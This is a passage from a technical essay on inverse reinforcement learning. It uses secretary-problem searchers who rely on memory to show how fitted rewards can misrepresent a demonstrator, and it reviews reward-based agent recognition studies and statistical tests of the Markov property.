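She is still searching at that point only if the candidate is her second or third. It is her second if nobody between applicant 1 and applicant $i$ was a candidate, which has probability $1/(i-1)$. It is her third if exactly one of them was. If that one was applicant $t$, the probability is $1/(i-1)$ multiplied by $1/(t-1)$, because $t$ succeeds with probability $1/t$ instead of failing with probability $(t-1)/t$. Adding over $t$ from 2 to $i-1$ gives $H(i-2)/(i-1)$, where $H(n)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$ is the harmonic number and $H(0)=0$. For $i\geq 2$ the apparent acceptance rate is therefore

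$$\frac{H(i-2)}{1+H(i-2)} .$$

At position 1 she never accepts. A similar count gives the acceptance probabilities for the successive non-candidate rule. Suppose $k=1$ and a searcher who has rejected everyone so far meets a candidate at position 5. She rejects again only if all four earlier applicants were candidates, which has probability 1/24. The probability that she is still searching after four applicants is 16/24, so she accepts with probability $1 - \frac{1/24}{16/24} = 15/16$.

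| Position | Cutoff after 2 | Third candidate | Successive non-candidate, $k=1$ | Optimal thresholds on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.647 | 0.9375 | 1 |

Only the first column looks like a deterministic rule. The searcher who counts candidates seems to accept or reject at random with about even odds at position 3, and to be slightly more willing to accept later. The one who waits for a non-candidate seems to make mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise, which roughly matches noisy models of behaviour.

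The last column is for a searcher who sees the values, knows the distribution and plays perfectly. To a learner who doesn't see the values, her choices at the first two positions look noisier than those of either searcher who uses memory. Apparent randomness can therefore come from memory, from information the learner lacks, or from real randomness, and the rates alone don't show which.

### Why matching frequencies cannot reveal memory

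The acceptance rates for the third-candidate rule define a Markov policy. A searcher with no memory could follow it by accepting with probability 0.5 at position 3, 0.6 at position 4, and so on. She would reach each position, and accept there, exactly as often as a searcher using the third-candidate rule.

To see why, work upwards from position 1, which both searchers reach and reject. Both therefore reach position 2 with probability 1/2, reject there, and reach position 3 with probability 1/3. Both accept there half the time. The probability of meeting a candidate at position 4 while still searching is then

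$$1\times\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac12\times\tfrac16+\tfrac16\times\tfrac14=0.208$$

for both, where the first factor in each term is the probability of rejecting at positions 1, 2 and 3. Both accept 60% of the time at position 4, so they also agree at position 5. They win equally often, with probability 0.292.

This is an instance of a classical theorem, which Cyrus Derman and Ralph Strauch proved in 1966 and which Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* covers. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that a demonstrator, with any amount of memory, is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Define a policy without memory by

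$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')} .$$

Then $\pi'$ produces the same $x(s,a)$ for every state and action, provided the expected counts are finite. As in the example, this is because the next state depends only on the present state and action, so equal numbers of departures from each state lead to equal numbers of arrivals everywhere else.

In a stronger version of the theorem, the Markov policy may change from step to step, and the frequencies agree at every step. Because the step number in the candidate process is the number of candidates seen so far, such a policy can follow the candidate-count rule exactly, by rejecting at steps 1 and 2 and accepting at step 3. Inverse reinforcement learning with one fixed policy for all steps cannot use the step number in this way. A policy that may change with the step can also follow the successive non-candidate rule with $k=1$, because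 a searcher who is still looking rejects a candidate only if every applicant so far has been a candidate, which is when the step number equals the position. It cannot follow the rule with $k=2$, because the searcher's choice can then differ even when the position and the step are the same. For example, when the fifth applicant is the third candidate, the searcher accepts if the earlier candidates were applicants 1 and 2, since two non-candidates came just before the fifth applicant, but rejects if they were applicants 1 and 3, since only one did.

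If later visits are discounted, the model has to match the discounted total, and the rate for the third-candidate rule becomes $\gamma H(i-2)/(1+\gamma H(i-2))$. A discount factor of 0.95 per candidate lowers the apparent rate at position 3 from 0.5 to 0.487, which is still between 0 and 1 even though the searcher never randomises.

The consequence for inverse reinforcement learning is quite general. The expected total of any reward $R(s,a)$ is $\sum x(s,a)R(s,a)$, so the searcher with memory and the one who tosses coins earn the same amount under every such reward. Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches average feature totals, receives the same totals from both. Methods that fit a reward by maximum likelihood are no better placed. If the behaviour model is a Markov policy $\pi_R$, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

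$$\sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\log\pi_R(a\mid s)+\text{constant},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is how often the demonstrator took action $a$ in state $s$. The constant contains the transition probabilities, which don't depend on the reward. Two demonstrators with the same frequencies therefore lead to the same estimate as the data grow, and collecting more searches doesn't help.

The full record distinguishes the searcher who counts candidates from the coin-tosser. When the second applicant is not a candidate and the third is, the one who counts always rejects the third applicant, while the coin-tosser accepts half the time. A statistical test could detect this difference, but the learner's likelihood loses it by pooling all visits to position 3.

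The same problem arises when interpreting experiments. Goldstein and colleagues compared several models of their players, including a "value oblivious" model in which each box has a fixed probability that the player stops there if its value is the largest so far. This is a Markov policy on positions. It described the data from players' first games better than the other models did. With seven boxes, the evidence for it was $10^{21}$ times that for a cutoff rule and $10^{40}$ times that for a candidate-count rule, both with occasional errors.

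The result is good evidence that beginners did not all use the same simple rule, but much weaker evidence that individual beginners had no rule or no memory. The rival models assigned one cutoff, or one count, to all the players. If some players accept the second candidate and others the third, no single count fits them all, but the value oblivious model can still match how often the group stops at each box.

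## Fitting a reward to a rule that the model cannot express

A learner can fit a reward to a searcher who counts candidates, even though the candidate process doesn't record her count. The fitting algorithm runs as usual and returns a reward for every position. Qiao and Beling (2013) did this on purpose because they only wanted to tell searchers apart.

### One decision process for each agent

Qiao and Beling call the task behaviour-based agent recognition. A program has records of many agents' decisions and must either label new agents when some are already labelled (classification) or, without any labels, group agents who decide in similar ways (clustering). Their examples are telling defensive drivers from aggressive ones and sorting website visitors by what they click. They were also interested in high-frequency trading, because regulators want to spot new trading algorithms but have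 "little hope in learning the precise strategies".

Their method has five steps:

1. Build one set of states and actions from the records of all agents. Take the transition probabilities from knowledge of the problem, or estimate them from the records.
2. Give each agent its own MDP with these states, actions and probabilities, whether or not any policy in it can match what the agent does.
3. Run an IRL algorithm on each agent's records. The result is a reward vector, with one number per state or per state and action.
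4. Train a classifier on the reward vectors and their labels, or cluster the vectors if there are no labels.
5. For a new agent, infer a reward vector in the same way and apply the classifier to it.

The method departs from ordinary IRL in step 2. Qiao and Beling acknowledge that their state space is "wholly inadequate" for modelling searchers who count candidates or non-candidates, but they still treat each decision as a choice of action in the MDP.

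For step 3 they use Bayesian estimation. The learner starts with a prior $p(r)$ over reward vectors and looks for the vector that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)}\log p(a\mid s,r)+\log p(r),$$

where the sum runs over all of the agent's recorded decisions. They use two versions, which differ in the likelihood $p(a\mid s,r)$ and in the prior.

### The Boltzmann version, worked by hand

One version uses the likelihood from the Boltzmann model, following a method that Monica Babes-Vroman and colleagues published in 2011. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. The algorithm starts from random weights. At each step, it computes $Q$ and the likelihood, then moves the weights a little in the direction that makes the recorded decisions more probable. The user chooses $\beta$ and the number of steps in advance.

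With five applicants, the fit is small enough to do by hand. Take the searcher who always accepts the third candidate. Her apparent acceptance rates at positions 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.647. Use the corrected process, in which accepting at position $i$ brings a reward $r_i$ once and ends the search, rejecting brings nothing, and there is no discounting. With two actions, the Boltzmann formula becomes

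$$\log\frac{\text{acceptance rate at } i}{\text{rejection rate at } i}=\beta\,(r_i-C_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the value of rejecting at position $i$ and continuing optimally. The reward is therefore $r_i = C_i$ plus the log-odds divided by $\beta$, and it can be computed from the last position backwards.

At position 5, rejecting is worth nothing. The odds of accepting are 11 to 6, whose logarithm is 0.606, so $r_5 = 0.606/\beta$. At position 4, a further candidate appears with probability 1/5, so continuing is worth $0.2\times0.606/\beta=0.121/\beta$. The odds are 3 to 2, which adds 0.405 and gives $r_4=0.527/\beta$. At position 3 the searcher accepts half the time. The log-odds are zero, so accepting must be worth exactly as much as continuing:

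$$r_3=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\tfrac14\times0.527+\tfrac{3}{20}\times0.606\right)=\frac{0.223}{\beta}.$$

The same calculation works for the successive non-candidate rule with $k=1$, whose acceptance rates at these positions are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9375. The table shows both fits, multiplied by $\beta$ and given relative to position 5, next to the chance that a candidate at each position is the best of all.

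| Position | Third candidate, $\beta r_i$ | Relative to position 5 | Successive non-candidate, $\beta r_i$ | Relative to position 5 | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.223 | 0.37 | 0.888 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.87 | 1.928 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.606 | 1 | 2.708 | 1 | 1 |

If both searchers want to hire the best applicant, the last column is the right answer. In the fitted rewards, however, a hire at position 3 is worth little more than a third of a hire at position 5 for each searcher. Neither searcher's rule includes a dislike of the third applicant. The low value comes from the searchers turning down half of the candidates they meet at that position, for reasons that the state doesn't record.

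For the third-candidate rule, the rates at positions 3 to 5 are also close to those of a very erratic searcher who wants only to win. With the true values and $\beta=0.6$, the Boltzmann model predicts 0.54, 0.59 and 0.65, against the actual 0.5, 0.6 and 0.647. A learner would need about 2,100 searches before the gap at position 3 reached twice its standard error. The choices at positions 1 and 2 distinguish her from the erratic searcher, who would accept there nearly half the time.

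The estimates of $r_1$ and $r_2$ run to minus infinity, because she never accepts at those two positions and every reduction in either reward makes her rejections there a little more probable. In practice, if the algorithm makes a fixed number of steps, the size of the estimates depends on that number. With a prior, it depends on the prior and the amount of data. Suppose $\beta=1$, the prior on $r_1$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the later rewards keep the values above. The estimate of $r_1$ is about −3.2 after 100 searches and about −5.1 after 1,000. The searcher seems to dislike hiring the first applicant more as the data grow, although her rule hasn't changed.

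Optimising the fitted reward gives a policy that differs from hers. When there are two actions and a free reward for each state, the Boltzmann fit makes accepting better than continuing exactly when the acceptance rate is above one half. The optimal policy for the fitted reward therefore takes her more frequent choice at each position. For the third-candidate rule, it rejects at positions 1 and 2, accepts at 4 and 5, and is indifferent at 3. Accepting at position 3 gives the cutoff after two applicants, which wins with probability 0.433, while rejecting there gives the cutoff after three, which wins with probability 0.35. With real data, her observed acceptance rate at position 3 falls above or below one half by chance, and this determines which cutoff the program adopts.

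Both cutoffs beat the searcher's 0.292. So a program can outperform the demonstrator at her presumed goal while using a reward that misstates it. It does better here because the fit treats her use of memory as noise, and her memory doesn't help her win. If her memory were useful, treating it as noise would discard some of that benefit.

### The Gaussian process version

In the Boltzmann version, someone has to choose the features that the reward depends on. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, removed this requirement. Their algorithm, GPIRL, gives each action $a$ its own reward function $r_a(s)$ and puts a Gaussian process prior on it. Under this prior, the rewards at any set of states have a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards at two states are correlated. The kernel should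 be

$$k_a(s,s')=\exp\left(-\tfrac12\kappa_a\lVert s-s'\rVert^2\right)+\sigma_a^2\,\delta(s,s'),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_a$ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. States with similar features therefore get similar rewards unless the data pull them apart.

Qiao and Beling print the exponent without its minus sign in both 2012 and 2013. This must be a misprint, because the covariance would then grow with distance, and the covariance of two distant states would exceed the variance of either, which is impossible. They also describe the covariance as falling with distance, and the closely related kernel in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) includes the minus sign.

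The likelihood works on preferences between actions. At each state, the learner assumes that the demonstrator strictly prefers every action she has taken there to every action she has not taken, and is indifferent among those she has taken. If $\hat a$ is a taken action and $\check a$ one not taken, the probability of the preference is

$$p(\hat a\succ_s\check a\mid r)=\Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,\check a)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

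where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. For two taken actions $\hat a$ and $\hat a'$, the likelihood is proportional to $\exp\left(-\tfrac12(Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,\hat a'))^2\right)$, which is highest when their values are equal.

The learner then minimises the negative logarithm of the posterior,

$$U(r)=\tfrac12\sum_a r_a^{\top}K_a^{-1}r_a-\sum\ln\Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,\check a)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\sum\left(Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,\hat a')\right)^2 .$$

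The first term comes from the prior, where $K_a$ is the matrix of kernel values. The second term sums over strict preferences and the third over indifferences. For a fixed policy, $Q$ is linear in the rewards, so if the learner takes the demonstrator's observed actions as the policy, $U$ is convex and every local minimum is global. Minimizing $U$ gives the maximum a posteriori estimate, which is the most probable reward vector given the prior and the data.

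The algorithm alternates between finding this estimate for the current values of $\kappa_a$, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma$ and adjusting those values to make the observed preferences more probable overall. Making the adjustment exactly would require an integral over all reward vectors, which the algorithm approximates by using a normal distribution around the current estimate (a Laplace approximation). The kernel also lets the learner predict rewards at states it has never observed.

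The noise parameter $\sigma$ helps the learner avoid the trivial solution that troubled Ng and Russell, a reward of zero everywhere. The same paper has a simpler version without noise, in which the learner picks the reward closest to its prior mean among those that make the demonstrated policy optimal. If the prior mean is zero, it picks the trivial solution. With noise, a reward of zero gives each observed preference a probability of only one half, so the data push the estimate away from zero.

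Qiao and Beling tested GPIRL on grids in which an agent heads for a goal square. Programs trained on the rewards it recovered reached the teacher's goal more often than programs trained on rewards from Ng and Russell's linear method, especially when there were few observations. Reinforcement learning was also faster with GPIRL's rewards, taking 35 seconds on a 30 by 30 grid compared with 75 for the linear method. Qiao and Beling suggest that their methods shape the reward, giving the program more feedback before it reaches the goal. If so, the recovered reward differs from the teacher's, even though the teacher behaved optimally.

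### What preferences leave out

The preferences record which actions the demonstrator has taken in a state, but not how often. A searcher who accepts one candidate in a hundred at position 3 therefore produces the same preferences as one who accepts half of them.

This changes the answer for the searcher who takes the third candidate. With enough data, the learner has examples of her both accepting and rejecting at positions 3, 4 and 5, so it treats her as indifferent at each. Suppose that rejecting brings no reward of its own. At position 5, indifference means that hiring is worth the same as hiring nobody, which is zero. Continuing from position 4 is then worth zero, so hiring at position 4 is too, and the same reasoning applies to position 3. The inferred reward would imply that she doesn't care whom she hires, or whether she hires anyone, as long as she doesn't hire one of the first two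 applicants.

The Boltzmann fit to the same records assigns the highest reward to hiring the fifth applicant. Her taking both actions in the same state means something different under each likelihood.

Other researchers have used the name GPIRL for a different algorithm. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Sergey Levine and colleagues (2011) also represent the reward as a Gaussian process, but build on the maximum entropy principle. Their likelihood does use frequencies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) extends that work by stacking Gaussian processes, so the algorithm learns the features together with the reward.

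### Matching feature totals

Qiao and Beling compared these methods with PROJ, the projection algorithm from Abbeel and Ng. It uses the demonstrator's average discounted feature totals, $\mu_E$, and has no likelihood. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, write the algorithm out line by line. It starts with a random reward, finds the optimal policy for it, and records that policy's feature totals as the current imitation $\bar\mu$. It then repeats four steps until $\bar\mu$ is close enough to $\mu_E$:

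1. Set the reward weights to the difference $\mu_E-\bar\mu$, which rewards whatever the demonstrator does more of than the imitation.
2. Find the optimal policy for this reward.
3. Compute that policy's feature totals $\mu_i$.
4. Move $\bar\mu$ along the line towards $\mu_i$, to the point closest to $\mu_E$.

The result is a set of rewards and a mixture of their optimal policies. To get a single reward from the set, Rucker and colleagues choose the one whose optimal policy comes closest to the demonstrator's totals.

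Suppose the features record the position at which the searcher hires, if she hires at all. The searcher who takes the third candidate hires at position 3 with probability 0.167, at position 4 with probability 0.125 and at position 5 with probability 0.092. If the algorithm happens to start from a policy that always hires the first applicant, the next reward is −1 for a hire at position 1 and equal to these probabilities for hires at positions 3, 4 and 5. Of these three positions, 3 now has the highest reward and 5 the lowest. Two steps later, the reward for position 3 is negative and position 5 has the highest.

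The imitation improves throughout, and one mixture of optimal policies matches the searcher exactly. It uses the cutoff after two applicants in half of searches, the cutoff after three in one sixth, the cutoff after four in one twelfth, and hires nobody in the remaining quarter. This mixture also wins with probability 0.292.

So each reward in the sequence only measures how the demonstrator differs from the imitation found so far. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's reward as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy the program has tried. The reward is therefore a poor guide to what the demonstrator wants. It seems a natural choice for recognising agents, because it measures how one agent differs from others, although the "others" here are the algorithm's own attempts.

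### The experiment on a grid

Qiao and Beling first tested recognition on a 10 by 10 grid. An agent's move succeeded with probability 0.65, failed with probability 0.15, and otherwise went in a random direction. They simulated 400 agents, 200 for each of two ways of crossing the grid. They recorded only six steps of each path, because agents who reach their destination are easy to tell apart using the raw records.

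They compared the reward vectors with two simpler descriptions of each agent. One, which they call feature trajectory, lists the states and actions along each path as numbers and averages the lists. The other, feature expectation, averages the discounted features of the states visited and ignores the actions. They then used k-means clustering to sort the agents into two groups and scored the result by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the groups found are unrelated to the true ones and 1 when they match.

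With 16 paths per agent, GPIRL's reward vectors scored 0.775, while the two simple descriptions and PROJ all scored below 0.02. If errors fall equally on both groups, 0.775 means about 15 of the 400 agents are in the wrong group, and 0.02 is little better than guessing. Every method failed with four paths. With 20 or more, GPIRL scored about 0.81, while the best of the other methods, the feature trajectory, reached only 0.165 with 200 paths.

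PROJ also produces rewards but did no better than the raw descriptions, so describing agents by a reward isn't enough to separate them. Qiao and Beling explain that six steps are too few for PROJ to estimate an agent's long-run feature totals. GPIRL uses only the actions an agent takes in the states it visits, and its kernel can extend that information to neighbouring squares.

It is somewhat unclear how the simulated agents behaved, because the published paper and Qiao and Beling's preprint describe them differently but contain the same table of scores. The agents followed one of two fixed policies with random noise added, according to the published paper, but the preprint describes them as behaving optimally for one of two rewards, with noise added. If the preprint is right, the agents satisfied GPIRL's assumptions, and the results on the grid are not evidence about demonstrators who break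 them.

### The experiment with searchers

Qiao and Beling used the secretary problem as the test for agents whose rules the MDP can't express. They wanted to use data from people, but the published experiments did not include the subjects' individual decisions, so they simulated searchers who used the cutoff rule, the successive non-candidate rule or the candidate-count rule. They added random noise to give each searcher a slightly different parameter.

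Every method, including the simple descriptions, correctly identified which of the three rules each searcher used. The design probably made this easier, because all the rules had the same parameter value. In the paper's notation, a cutoff of 1 means accepting the first applicant and a count of 1 means accepting the second candidate, so equal parameters produce very different searches. A cutoff of 2 and a count of 1 are the same rule, so no method could have separated them.

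The harder task was to separate searchers who used the same rule with different parameters. For each rule, Qiao and Beling simulated 300 searchers, 100 for each of three parameter values, and clustered them. The table compares clustering on features computed directly from the records with clustering on the fitted rewards, again by normalised mutual information.

| Searches per agent | Cutoff, raw | Cutoff, reward | Successive non-candidate, raw | Successive non-candidate, reward | Candidate count, raw | Candidate count, reward |
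|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 41 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 91 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The rewards had the largest advantage over the raw features when there were few searches. With 91 searches, the raw features did almost as well for the cutoff rule, but the rewards still did much better for the successive non-candidate rule. No policy in the MDP matches that second rule, so the method could recognise the searcher even with a wrong model of her.

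For the candidate-count rule, the score from the rewards stopped improving at about 0.65 after 41 searches, and the score from the raw features overtook it. With three equal groups, a score of 0.58 results when one group stands out perfectly and the other two are completely mixed, so 0.65 is only a little better. The score from the raw features was still improving, so the records contained more information about the count than the rewards captured.

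Qiao and Beling don't explain the plateau. They call the method in this table Bayesian IRL, which could refer to either of their two versions. If it was GPIRL, its use of preferences may have caused the plateau. As searches accumulate, a counting searcher both accepts and rejects at more and more positions, until the records of two searchers with different counts produce nearly the same preferences. A cutoff searcher never does both at the same position, so more data only makes her inferred preferences more precise.

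### Why a wrong reward can still identify an agent

A reward vector contains no information that the records lack, because the algorithm computes it from the records and from assumptions that are the same for every agent. Its advantage over the records must come from how it arranges that information. When an agent's acceptance rates are strictly between 0 and 1, the Boltzmann fit gives different rewards for different rates. The rewards can therefore distinguish agents with different rates, even if they don't match what the agents want.

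The fit can make fingerprints easier to sort in at least three ways. The MDP supplies the transition probabilities, so chance variation in when candidates appear matters less. The prior smooths estimates at positions an agent has seldom visited. And k-means sorts by distance, so putting the data on another scale can change the groups even if it adds no information.

None of these requires the numbers to be rewards. Qiao and Beling did not report a natural comparison, each searcher's acceptance rate at each position, smoothed by the same kind of prior. Their raw features were a weak alternative on the grid, because feature expectation leaves out the actions and feature trajectory averages the index numbers of squares as if they were quantities. The experiments show that fitted rewards beat these particular descriptions when data are scarce, but not that a reward is the best summary of an agent.

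The secretary experiment counts against the method as a way to infer objectives. The simulated searchers followed rules and had no rewards, so there was no true objective to compare the estimates with. Suppose that all 300 cutoff searchers had wanted to hire the best applicant and differed only in where they thought it best to start accepting. Inferring their objectives accurately would have put them all in one group. The method scored 1.00 because it found three groups, by turning differences in the rule into differences in the reward.

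### Traders

Qiao and Beling wrote that only harder problems could validate their ideas, particularly ones with human decision makers, such as stock trading. *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies* (Yang, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012) had already used the linear method and simulated markets to characterise traders by the rewards most likely to have produced their actions. *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2015) used real data, a month of orders for E-Mini S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the American stock index.

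Their MDP has 243 states, one for each combination of five quantities classed as low, neutral or high. Four measure the imbalance between buy and sell orders at different prices, and the fifth is the trader's inventory. The actions are placing or cancelling orders in different price ranges and trading at the market price. Yang and colleagues recognised that a trader's policy might depend on history. Inventory captures some of that history because it adds up the trader's past trades, and GPIRL treats the rest as noise.

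They took the ten accounts with the largest trading volume and 80 samples of activity from each. For every pair of accounts, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups, on 60 samples from each account and tested it on the remaining 20. With GPIRL's rewards it identified the right account 96.5% of the time on average. With rewards from the linear method it managed 60.4%, where guessing gives 50%. (Their conclusion puts the advantage at 6%, which doesn't match these figures.)

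The 96.5% probably overestimates how well the method would recognise a trader in new data. Yang and colleagues describe four two-hour samples per account per day, which gives the 80 samples over 20 trading days. The two morning samples overlap by an hour, as do the two afternoon samples. If they split the samples at random, about three in four test samples shared an hour of trading with a training sample from the same account. The linear method had the same advantage and did badly, so the overlap can't explain everything. But GPIRL's reward has a value for every state and action and can store more detail, so it may have gained more from seeing the same hour twice. Training on the first three weeks and testing on the fourth would settle this.

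The task was also to recognise accounts, and the data had no true labels for strategies. Yang and colleagues therefore clustered the reward vectors and compared the groups with their own visual reading of each trader's daily volume and end-of-day position. Among the ten largest accounts, they judged three to be opportunistic traders and the rest high-frequency traders. The groups from GPIRL matched this, while the linear method and an earlier rule based on summary statistics each missed one of the three. With ten randomly chosen accounts, GPIRL and the linear method both matched the researchers' judgement, and the rule got one account wrong. Agreement with that judgement on twenty accounts is modest support, especially because it was based on volume and positions, much the same information as the rule used.

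### Simulated soldiers, and predicting an opponent

Rucker and colleagues had true labels because they generated the behaviour. They simulated 36 matches in a combat game between a red force, which always assaulted, and a blue force, which they steered towards assault in 12 matches, a flanking attack in 13 and falling back in 11. The game's program controlled the individual soldiers. They fitted a reward to the blue force's behaviour in each match, using a version of PROJ that replaces the hand-picked features with a kernel, which measures how similar two situations are.

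A classifier then predicted the strategy in each match after training on the other 35. It was right in 26 matches (72%) when it used the rewards and 22 (61%) when it used the feature totals from which the algorithm had computed them, a difference that could easily be chance. It was worse at recognising flanking from the rewards than from the feature totals. Most of the matches that clustering could not place had started with the two forces very close together, and the soldiers died before the strategy had much effect.

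Rucker and colleagues argue that a reward is useful even when recognition doesn't require it, because it can predict what an opponent will do when the situation changes. The opponent may no longer follow a policy copied from old matches, but the learner can compute a new policy from the reward. They tested this by replacing one soldier with a program that optimised the fitted reward. The program's path followed the original soldier's at first but diverged towards the end, which they attribute to the small amount of data.

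This argument requires a correct reward for the opponent, whereas recognition does not. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) proves that even unlimited data from two players with fixed policies can be insufficient to identify a strategically useful reward. A reward may perfectly explain the behaviour of an approximately optimal opponent and still fail to predict how that opponent responds to a new strategy. The problem can be much worse for an opponent who follows a rule of thumb, such as the third-candidate searcher. If the number of applicants rose from five to twenty, she would still take the third candidate, but a program relying on her fitted reward would have no value to assign to a hire at positions 6 to 20.

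## Checking whether the demonstrator fits the model

An IRL algorithm returns a reward even when the demonstrator violates the algorithm's assumptions, as it did for the searcher who always takes the third candidate. The violation is often detectable from the same records. A learner should first check whether the demonstrator's choices depend on memory, then whether any objective would explain them, and finally how well the fitted model predicts choices it hasn't seen. The memory check comes first because the other two use pooled data, and a demonstrator with memory can pass them.

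### Splitting the acceptance rates

The third-candidate searcher accepts 60% of the candidates she meets at position 4. The learner can split these meetings by the number of earlier candidates. With one earlier candidate, the fourth applicant is her second candidate and she always rejects. With two, the applicant is her third and she always accepts. A searcher who accepts at random with probability 0.6 would accept about 60% in both groups.

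This check needs little data. In 100 searches she meets about 21 candidates at position 4, of which about 8 follow one earlier candidate and 13 follow two. If the number of earlier candidates did not affect her choices, the chance that those choices would separate the two groups so cleanly would be about one in 200,000.

The table shows the same split at position 3 for several kinds of searcher.

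| Demonstrator | Pooled rate | One earlier candidate | Two earlier candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff after 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third candidate | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Successive non-candidate, $k=1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser with rate 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal thresholds on values | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Equal mix of cutoff after 1 and cutoff after 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |

The split separates the two searchers who use memory from the coin-tosser and from each other. The searcher who sees values hidden from the learner nearly passes this check. Her rates differ slightly because the candidates she has already rejected must have had low values, but detecting the difference would take tens of thousands of searches.

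The last row is a false alarm, because nobody in the mixed group has memory. Searchers with a cutoff after 1 are still searching at position 3 only if the second applicant wasn't a candidate, so everyone who reaches position 3 after two candidates has the later cutoff and rejects. One person who changes her cutoff halfway through the experiment produces the same pattern. The learner should therefore run the check separately for each person, within a period when her rule is stable.

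The check can also miss memory, because it only detects dependence on the parts of the history that the learner chose to split by. In their early choices, Goldstein and colleagues' players were influenced by whether they had won the previous game, which a split by earlier candidates wouldn't show. Trying many splits helps, but at the 5% level about one in twenty will look significant by chance.

### A general test of the Markov property

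Tabulating works when the states and the memory take only a few values. With continuous measurements, no state occurs twice, so the learner needs a statistical model. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, proposed what they believe is the first valid test of the Markov assumption for sequential decisions. The test checks whether the next state is independent of the past, given the present state and action.

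Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $X_t$ the pair of state and action. The test uses two predictions. A forward learner predicts the next state from the current pair, and a backward learner reconstructs the previous pair from the current one. If the environment is Markov, the forward learner's errors should be unrelated to the backward learner's errors. To catch any kind of relationship, and not only a linear one, Shi and colleagues apply the predictions to waves of the form $\exp(i\mu^\top S)$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit and $\mu$ a frequency. The averages of these waves over all frequencies determine a distribution completely. The condition is

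$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(e^{i\mu^\top S_{t+q+1}}-\varphi(\mu\mid X_{t+q})\right)\left(e^{i\nu^\top X_{t-1}}-\psi(\nu\mid X_t)\right)\right]=0$$

for all frequencies $\mu,\nu$ and all gaps $q\geq0$, where $\varphi$ is the forward prediction and $\psi$ the backward one.

The equation holds if either prediction is correct. This property, called double robustness, keeps errors in the machine-learning predictions from dominating the result. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues used random forests for both predictions, drew 100 random pairs of frequencies and tried gaps of up to 8. They fitted the forests on some trajectories and computed the products on others. The test rejects the Markov assumption if the largest average product exceeds a threshold obtained by simulation.

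If the test rejects, the learner can add the previous measurement and action to the state and test again, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. Shi and colleagues did this with eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state was the average blood glucose, the carbohydrates eaten and the exercise taken in the past hour, and the action was the insulin dose. With one to four hours in the state, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours. They then learned a dosing policy for each length of memory on three patients and estimated its value on the other three. Four hours gave the best average value, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour. But two hours gave −57.53 and eight hours −54.85, so with six patients the case for exactly four is weak.

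Some environments stay non-Markov no matter how much of the past the state includes. In the tiger problem, a standard test case, an agent listens to find out which of two doors hides a tiger, but sometimes mishears. The tiger's position affects everything the agent hears, but no number of past sounds reveals it with certainty. In almost all settings, the test rejected the Markov assumption in well over half of the simulations, and it did so more often with more data. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's position to the state, the test rejected the assumption about as rarely as it should when the assumption holds.

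*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou et al., 2023) introduces a successor that replaces the random forests with generative neural networks, which learn the whole distribution of the next and previous observations. In the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi (2025) compares both tests on the diabetes data and considers the newer one more reliable, because the older one sometimes rejects true Markov models too often. The newer test's p-values were 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240 for memories of one, two, three and four hours. Shi uses the 5% level, at which both tests select four hours. At the 1% level of the 2020 analysis, the newer test would have stopped at three hours or even two, so the chosen length of memory depends on the conventional significance level as well as on the data.

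### The environment's memory and the demonstrator's

These tests check whether the environment has memory, not whether the demonstrator does. Shi and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's actions depend only on the current state. In the secretary problem, the next candidate's position depends only on the current candidate's position, regardless of how the searcher decides. The third-candidate searcher's records would therefore give a correct test no reason to reject. Her memory would also weaken the test, because the backward half of its double robustness relies on Shi and colleagues' assumption, which she violates.

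A learner can use the same method to test whether the demonstrator's policy is Markov, by predicting her action instead of the next state. The simplest such test is to split acceptance rates.

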